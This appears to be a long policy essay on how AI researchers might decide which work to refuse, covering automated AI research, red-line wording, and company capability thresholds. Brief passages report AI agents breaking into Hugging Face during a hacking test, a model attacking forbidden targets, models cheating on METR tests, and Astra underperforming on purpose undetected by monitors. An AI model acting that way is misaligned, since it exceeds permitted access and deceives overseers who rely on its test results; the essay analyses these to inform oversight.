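The doctoral student in Task C wants to halve the computing needed to train a model. The book version of Article VIII would bar him from starting if his method might work on frontier models. Under the November version, he would have to decide whether halving the computing is a dramatic reduction. It equals less than eight months of ordinary progress, but few individual researchers achieve that much. He also can't be sure that a method tested on a handful of chips will work in a large run. His supervisor would face the same question, because the ban also covers supervising.

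The student could still make a clear personal promise not to work on making general-purpose models cheaper to train. He chooses his own subject, so he could apply the promise before spending a year on a project, and other students would understand it. It would also cover much more than a limit on the size of his experiments. But hospitals and small laboratories would lose a cheaper way to train their own models, and he might lose a good thesis.

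A promise to avoid certain subjects works less well for unplanned discoveries. Suppose an interpretability researcher is looking for signs that a language model conceals information from its users. She notices that a large group of the model's components does almost nothing during the first half of training, and that leaving them out would cut the cost of the run by a fifth. Neither version of Article VIII would clearly have stopped her from starting, and she can't refuse a discovery she has already made. The book version would restrict any attempt to turn it into a better training method, and the article on verification would give her a secure way to report it. At an AI company today, the people most interested in her result might be her own colleagues.

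She could prepare for this by agreeing with her employer, before the project begins, on who will see findings that could make training cheaper. She could also decline to develop them herself. Both choices require a human researcher, and AI companies are trying to automate much of this research. *The Closing Window* warns that if they succeed, restrictions aimed at human researchers will be far less effective.

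## Refusing to automate AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and improve AI systems. A company whose systems could do all of that work could continue its research even if most of its researchers resigned. Anyone who hopes refusals will slow dangerous work therefore has a particular reason to refuse to help automate AI research before the automation succeeds.

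Many people also fear how fast it could go. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again. The mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s how this might lead to an "intelligence explosion". Suppose people take six months to build the first system in the series, and each system then builds its successor in two-thirds of the time its own construction took. The total time for the whole series, however long, would be at most:

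6 + 4 + 2.7 + … = 6 / (1 − 2/3) = 18 months

In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or data would interrupt the series. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals may not shrink at all. But nobody knows the ratio, and even a few quick rounds could leave people unable to check what the systems were doing.

Some of the people worried about automating AI research work at AI companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) reports that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Others think the fear is exaggerated. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic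 warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, sees AI-written code as a sign that the tool is helpful, not as a cause for alarm.

Automated AI research is a better target for refusal than large training runs or cheaper training methods in two ways: hospitals and schools can use AI without it, and nobody has yet automated the whole process. Giving it up would still mean losing some benefits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety and build defences against other AI systems. The company also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

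### The Beijing statement, word by word

The best-known attempt to word a ban came in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and other leading figures in the field, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, Chinese officials responded enthusiastically.

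Taken literally, "itself" covers very little. A language model that writes better training code helps to create a different model but doesn't change its own parameters. The scientists addressed this in their next sentence by extending the limit to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The limit still doesn't cover an agent that trains a slightly weaker and much cheaper version of itself, even though thousands of cheap copies might get more research done than the original.

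"Improve" is harder to define. Since 2022 Anthropic has trained models partly on their own criticisms of their answers. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In both cases AI helped to improve AI without causing an intelligence explosion. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a stricter definition suggested by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, who count only improvements that last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems. This would exclude a chatbot correcting one answer but might include AlphaEvolve.

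Campaigners and politicians also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In September 2026 Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, called for an immediate limit on AI companies' use of it (Brakel 2026, in *We must pressure AI companies*). A day earlier, Congressman Ro Khanna had proposed banning it before anyone acquired the ability, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Brakel presumably meant the help that companies already get from AI, while Khanna meant AI that trains itself without people. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology controls, calls self-improvement "a spectrum" rather than a single threshold. A researcher who promises to avoid it has to decide where on that spectrum to stop.

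The word "approval" leaves open what a person must approve and how often. A director could approve a year of automated research in one email, or engineers could approve every change to the code. "Explicit" at least means that silence doesn't count as approval, and "human" means that one AI system can't approve another's work. But a person who approves hundreds of changes a day may not understand any of them.

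The word "assistance" makes the statement stricter because it requires people to take part in the work. Without it, a company could approve the work and leave the rest to machines. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) omits the word when quoting the statement in its introduction but includes it in its interview questions. The scientists behind the statement did not specify how much help would be enough. They said that developers should have to prove their systems would not cross the line, and that experts should work out how to test for it before the risk became serious.

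### What 25 researchers thought

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, of 182 invited, about their views on automating their work. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Twenty of the researchers interviewed named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path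 to automation, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas.

The participants disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw three difficulties. Field and colleagues call the first the specification problem, which a forecasting researcher at a non-profit described this way: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A limit on the size of training runs has this problem.

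A second difficulty was verifying and enforcing a limit. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might require unacceptable surveillance. A limit could also prevent useful work if set too early, and would be useless if set too late. A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least visible to everyone. Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report their progress in automating research.

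Verification matters less to a researcher who refuses work on her own, since she knows whether she has kept her promise. But the problems of wording and timing affect her as much as they affect a government. Reporting by companies would help her learn what her work contributes to, but she would still have to decide when to stop.

The study cannot show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues recruited participants through related papers and workshops, professional contacts and other participants' suggestions, not at random, and about six in seven of the people they invited did not take part. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews predate the rapid changes of 2026, which may have shifted some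 opinions in either direction.

### One agent for every customer

Coding agents make it harder to specify which work to refuse, because the same product can repair a shop's website or write code for training AI models. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine learning research. If so, an engineer who improves an ordinary commercial coding agent also helps to automate AI research, even if the product isn't meant for that.

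Anthropic sells its coding agent, Claude Code, and also uses it to build new versions of Claude. Customers use the agent for many kinds of work, and Anthropic has written of agents becoming "embedded in non-coding work". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company used Claude to investigate a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, when it would normally have taken two or three days. A bank would want the same skill to fix a failing computer system.

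The difference between a commercial coding agent and one that automates AI research often lies in what the company allows the agent to do. An agent that repairs websites doesn't need access to a training cluster, the large group of chips a company uses to train models. To automate AI research, somebody has to give the agent that access, connect it to the company's unpublished code and let it start experiments. This work is separate from building the agent, and the people doing it know they are helping to automate AI research. Refusing it would not affect the commercial product, but the refusal would come late, because other engineers would already have built an agent capable of doing the research.

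### When should a researcher have stopped?

The companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their work they have automated. They define the measures and calculate the figures themselves, and nobody outside the companies has checked them.

| Measure | Figure | How the company defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Share of lines added to the company's production code that it can trace to Claude |
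| Anthropic: research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI: work by agents | 3.1 workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | Total running time of coding agents in the research organization, in eight-hour days |
| OpenAI: "research intern" | Reached by September 2026 | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

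These figures measure different things. Lines of code are easy to count, but a line that repairs a button counts as much as one that changes how a model learns. Anthropic's executives have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The 26% figure, up from under 1% in February, comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development. It is closer to what worries people, but it depends on how Anthropic's models classify what counts as leading.

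eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure for agents' running time shows how much work its researchers delegate, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night without success adds to the total. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI did report that researchers had to intervene at least once in over half of the intern's successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

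Even so, the direction is clear, and a researcher who had intended to stop before things went too far may find it hard to say when that is. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's new code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80% fifteen months later. At first, engineers copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. Then agents edited whole files, and later the agents ran the code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. Each step made a familiar tool somewhat more useful, so an engineer who had accepted one had little reason to refuse the next.

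She could have decided in advance to stop when agents did more work than people. Measured by running time, that happened at OpenAI in June 2026 or soon after, and the company told the public in September. An employee without access to the internal figures would have learned about it months too late, and she might still have wondered whether running time was the right measure.

A better place to stop is where people hand a particular decision to an AI system. The Chinese researchers' five stages suggest where that point might be. In the first stage, the system carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then begins to choose how to improve itself, and later decides what new information it needs. In the last stage, it improves its own methods of improvement. Carrying out a plan differs in kind from choosing one, and Schelling thought people could recognize such differences without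 negotiating.

But a person can hand over that choice a little at a time. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed all the experiments. The score measured how much of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's best performance was closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing, although the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models. An engineer who had decided to stop when AI began to choose for itself could reasonably disagree with another about whether this experiment had reached that point.

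Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It collected 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice in 64% of cases. When the human's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People were therefore still contributing judgement that AI could not reliably replace, and a researcher who stopped work then could still have withheld it.

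### Proposals for a usable line

One possible rule would limit the share of research that AI does without supervision. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research group LawAI, suggests that companies disclose roughly what share of their computing power goes to research that AI assists or directs, and which steps require human approval. A regulator could use these reports to set a limit. The best argument for this rule is that companies already collect much of the data, and a limit could allow plenty of help from AI while keeping people in charge of most of the work.

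The main objection is that a share depends on what people count. Agents account for about 76% of the working time in OpenAI's research organization (3.1 ÷ 4.1), but for hardly any of its high-level planning. Anthropic's two measures in the table give over 80% and 26%. A company could choose whichever figure kept it below the limit. A single engineer also cannot see the share for the whole company or tell which task will push it over the limit.

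An engineer could more easily apply a rule that people must make certain decisions. OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A company's rules could reserve these decisions for people and add others, such as whether to start a large training run or give an agent new permissions. The engineer could then refuse to build software that would let an agent take any of these steps without a person's consent. She could tell from the design whether her code did this, and her colleagues would probably reach the same conclusion.

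The weakness of this rule is that the decision may become a formality. At 3.1 hours of agent work per hour of human work, a researcher who only supervised would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now also checks proposed changes. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to try to remove people "by all means" once people became the bottleneck.

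Even careful human decisions would slow the process less than one might expect. Anthropic explains the reason with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people's decisions take up a fraction h of the time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose setting directions takes 5% of research time today, and people keep doing it while AI does the rest ten times faster. Research as a whole would go 1 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 6.9, times faster. No matter how fast the AI became, the speedup could not exceed 20 times unless people also set directions faster. A rule that keeps these decisions with people therefore limits the speed of research, but the limit may be very high.

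In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and an experiment at Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

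A waiting period is unusually easy to apply. An Anthropic engineer can look up when the company finished training the model and, if only ten days have passed, refuse to use it for capability research. She doesn't have to judge how much automation is too much, but she still has to decide whether a project is capability or safety research, which is hard in cases like reinforcement learning from human feedback.

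Critics usually complain that 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a scenario in which self-improvement takes off and six more generations of Claude lead to a far more capable system. Waiting 14 days per generation would add 84 days to that process, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. Those extra months could be valuable if the process would otherwise take less than a year, but only if people used them to make the next model safer.

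The company could also go on using its previous model while it waited. OpenAI's experience suggests that researchers get around such limits by moving work to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Teams gave other models 17.2% more computing power, which made up for about 85% of the reduction, though some of that work may have been safer.

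A ban agreed by the United States and China would go furthest. Khanna wants a treaty that both countries can verify, and supports a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause some advanced AI development. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, wants a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. An agreement would remove the most common excuse for continuing, that a rival will do the work anyway. Khanna argues that China has reason to agree because its government doesn't want to lose control of AI either.

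LawAI doubts that China would accept such a ban without getting something in return. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so these companies hope to catch up by finding better algorithms, and AI could help them search. If China agreed to stop using AI for this while the controls remained, it would give up its best chance of catching up. LawAI suggests that the United States offer China equal access to chips in return for a ban. This might persuade China, but LawAI acknowledges that Chinese companies could then catch up with American ones or overtake them.

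There is some evidence that the US and Chinese governments take the danger seriously. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. But the journal did not call for a slowdown, and the Chinese company Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Verifying a slowdown would also be difficult. Anthropic says it would probably slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

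A treaty would give a researcher an official definition and some assurance that her refusal would not simply help a foreign competitor. But if it used Khanna's definition, "AI that can train itself", it would not yet forbid anything she could be asked to finish. She would still need her own rule for which steps toward such AI to refuse.

### Exercises for coding agents

The researcher in Task B can write her exercises for coding agents without removing a human decision or letting an agent start a training run. A waiting period would apply only if she used a new model to help her. Yet each exercise an agent completes may make it better at AI research.

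She could draw the line by subject and refuse to write exercises about AI research itself. Anthropic tests each new model with such an exercise, giving Claude code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as savings in real training runs, but it is easy to tell this exercise from one that isn't AI research, such as fixing a website's broken shopping basket.

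Colleagues could easily share this rule, and it would not affect the company's ordinary business. Some cases would remain unclear, such as an exercise in speeding up matrix multiplication, which is used in both AI training and weather forecasting. The rule would also miss much of the danger, because an agent that has learned to find bugs in accounting software can look for them in training code.

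As with an evaluator's questions, it also matters whether the company uses an exercise to train the agent or only to test what the agent can already do.

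## Refusing work past a capability threshold

People worry about large training runs and automated research because of what the finished system might be able to do. A capability threshold sets a limit on that ability directly, and developers test the model to see whether it has passed the limit. A researcher could promise, for example, to stop working on any model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The most ambitious promise of this kind is never to build superintelligence.

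### Naming the thing nobody should build

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also published the 2023 letter about GPT-4, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who also signed, counted 32,214 names at the time of writing.

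The institute gave two definitions of superintelligence. The introduction to the statement refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at 70% of such tasks would be superintelligence by the second definition but not by the first.

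Signatories also disagreed about what they had asked for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. According to thezvi, it rules out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. To apply that reading, a researcher would have to estimate the chance, and a colleague with a different forecast could reach a different answer.

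Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could enforce such a prohibition without a global body that had dangerous powers of its own. He also couldn't see how existing research would continue if developers had to establish safety first. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. Tegmark's comparison defends the campaign well, because a campaign can win support first and leave the drafting to lawmakers. It helps researchers less, because recognising that a half-trained model will outperform everyone is much harder than recognising that a factory worker is a child.

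A month earlier, Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, explained in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* why definitions by outcome tend to fail as law. The proposals Hernandez discussed would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) and define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule that depends on the final harm cannot take effect until the harm has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. Nuclear agreements instead concern earlier stages. For example, international inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. Hernandez suggested, purely as illustrations, that an AI ban might cover systems able to copy themselves, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

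The October statement avoids the worst of this problem because it defines superintelligence by ability, not by extinction, but nobody can confirm the ability until the system exists. Existing laws have a similar weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places with no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU. It found that prohibitions there concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

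One reader told Hernandez that campaigners for the American assault weapons ban had used a short slogan, although the law needed far more detail. Hernandez agreed that slogans can be short but said campaigners need an answer when a lawmaker asks for specifics. Another reader said the law's details had served its purpose badly, because many of the features it listed affected little more than a gun's appearance and it did not cover more powerful hunting rifles. If so, the legislators ran into the specification problem that Field and colleagues' participants described, since a gun dealer could apply the list easily but the list was a poor guide to which guns were more dangerous.

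Governments have not yet supplied an equivalent list for AI. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose more than 200 prominent signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked them to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Jackson and colleagues describe it as an appeal for clear and verifiable thresholds for unacceptable risks. The Call offered examples but left the choice of limits to governments. In July 2026, that year's Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still listed defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research priority.

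In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, proposed a more concrete description of what to avoid. He would put the strictest limits on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes may be highly intelligent, but it works on one problem and takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive, and a simple chatbot can discuss anything but waits for instructions. Aguirre would let people keep building systems like these.

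An engineer can use this description to identify which property her task would add. If her manager wants her to connect a powerful general model to the internet and let it work unattended for days, she knows beforehand that she would be adding autonomy. But each property is a matter of degree, and companies already sell coding agents that have a good deal of all three. The researcher in Task B, who writes exercises for such agents, can tell that she is making them more intelligent and more autonomous, but she has no way to tell how much is too much.

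### High, Critical and CB-2

AI companies have written more exact thresholds for their own use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
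| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
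| What the company must do | Secure the model during development and add safeguards before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every major model before release, and sometimes call for deeper studies by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders also test a model when OpenAI thinks the model warrants it and suitable testers are available.

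Anthropic has two AI capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 if it can significantly help better-equipped groups make new kinds, which could be far more destructive. Anthropic's staff do most of the testing, with help from outside specialists. Once a model passes CB-1, the company adds filters that block help with weapons and guards the model more closely against theft. Models that reach CB-2 need stronger protection.

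Terms such as "meaningful" and "significantly" make these thresholds less exact than they look. Jackson and colleagues write that "meaningful uplift" correctly identifies a worry about biological weapons, but that nobody has defined a measure that would let people enforce it consistently. Two evaluators could watch the same amateur make progress with a model's help and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

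The companies also decide how much harm matters. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on large AI models sets a much lower bar for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who adopts OpenAI's thresholds would also adopt its view of which disasters are large enough to count.

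OpenAI's Critical threshold for fully automated AI research is open to the same objection that Hernandez made to bans defined by extinction. OpenAI gives an early and a late sign that a model has reached it. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that the model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. An engineer who waited for the late sign to refuse would already have worked through months of the acceleration she meant to avoid.

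### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, at the same level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

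Over the next few weeks OpenAI gathered more evidence, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI assembled 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

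On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. Two days later the company began releasing what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". It at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

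The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so it did not stop. The company treated Critical as a point at which to add protection. An employee who had promised to stop work at Critical had therefore made a stricter commitment than the company had.

She would also have had to choose a date. The table lists the main ones and what she could still have withheld at each.

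| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What she could have refused |
|---|---|---|
| February | Treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time | All later work to make its models better at hacking |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Further training to make Astra more capable |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Work on that run |
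| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Final preparations for release |
| 3 September | Began the release | Work on more capable successors |

If she had waited for the official designation, she would have stopped two days before the release, when Astra was almost finished. Stopping on 7 August would have been better. The framework calls for "extreme caution" with models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, so she could have treated the threshold as crossed when OpenAI could not rule that out.

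That rule could require her to stop often, because tests can rarely rule an ability out. Suppose a model fails at all *n* attacks in a test, and each attempt is independent. The highest success rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 14%. An attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower rate than that. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A cautious researcher might accept the risk of stopping too early to avoid stopping too late, but her manager could fairly point out that the model had failed every test.

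Refusing in February is the only option in the table that would have kept her from helping to build a Critical model at all. She would have had to give up seven months of work on models that OpenAI considered safe to release with safeguards, and to forecast, without any test results, that the next few models would reach Critical.

A capability threshold is much more useful for deciding whether to take on the next task. OpenAI restarted a run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, three weeks after publicly announcing that Astra might be Critical. A researcher asked to work on that run could have known this and refused before starting, and her colleagues had read the same announcement. A workable promise might therefore be not to make a model or its successors more capable once the developer says it cannot rule out that the model is Critical.

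The promise to refuse work should not cover protective work. In August, OpenAI's staff were isolating the computers on which they tested Astra, training it to refuse harmful requests and building systems to monitor it. If they had stopped, the model would have been just as capable but less well safeguarded. But protective work and capability work are not always separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company now trains its most capable models to behave safely during the same reinforcement learning runs that improve their abilities, so an engineer who keeps such a run going is doing both kinds of work.

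### Trouble below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the model responsible was unreleased and was not Astra. Astra was the first model to receive the Critical designation, so the model that broke into Hugging Face had not received it. A researcher who had promised to stop only at Critical could have worked on that model before and after the attack without breaking the promise.

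After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and built tests that imitated the circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, went after forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If those results carry over to real work, Astra was the safer model to leave alone with a hacking task, even though it was more capable. Jackson and colleagues point out more generally that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. The harm also depends on how a model behaves, who uses it, and how well potential victims defend themselves.

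### What tests can miss

Measurements of ability can also be badly wrong. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, reports each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task. A researcher who had promised to stop at a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, could not have known whether to stop.

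A model might also hide what it can do. In tests designed to provoke evasion, OpenAI pushed Astra to perform worse than it could without getting caught, and the company's monitors failed to detect it. OpenAI reported that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, a researcher who relies on a low score has to trust that the model performed as well as it could. Bengio and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of designing tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

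Even an honest test result can go out of date. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. Someone could give last year's model better tools and find that it now crosses a threshold. Its makers would then have helped build a dangerous model, though no test result they had could have shown the danger.

OpenAI has suggested a measure that might give more warning. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, on 30 November 2026 the company proposed that leading developers agree on shared thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It named perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

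perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave the first token when predicting it, *p*₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on through *n* tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

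Developers can often estimate a large model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by extrapolating from smaller models, so an engineer might learn before a run began that it would cross an agreed level. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity threshold would also account for more efficient algorithms, because they lower perplexity without extra computing. But perplexity measures general skill at prediction, and no particular value marks the point at which a model can attack a browser. Training after the main run can also greatly improve a model's abilities without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI acknowledges that measures of intelligence do not show whether people can control a system, and suggests that developers first prove they can monitor it.

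### When the employer rewrites the rule

A company can change a threshold, or what it does when a model reaches one. OpenAI once said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. In 2025, it revised its safety framework to let itself release a more dangerous model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). It must announce that it is doing so, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks, so an employee worried about AI propaganda could no longer use the framework to decide when to stop work.

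In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, the company was still rewriting it.

Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's equivalent of OpenAI's framework. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But an employee who had relied on the pledge to decide when to stop work would have lost her threshold, even if she was as worried as before.

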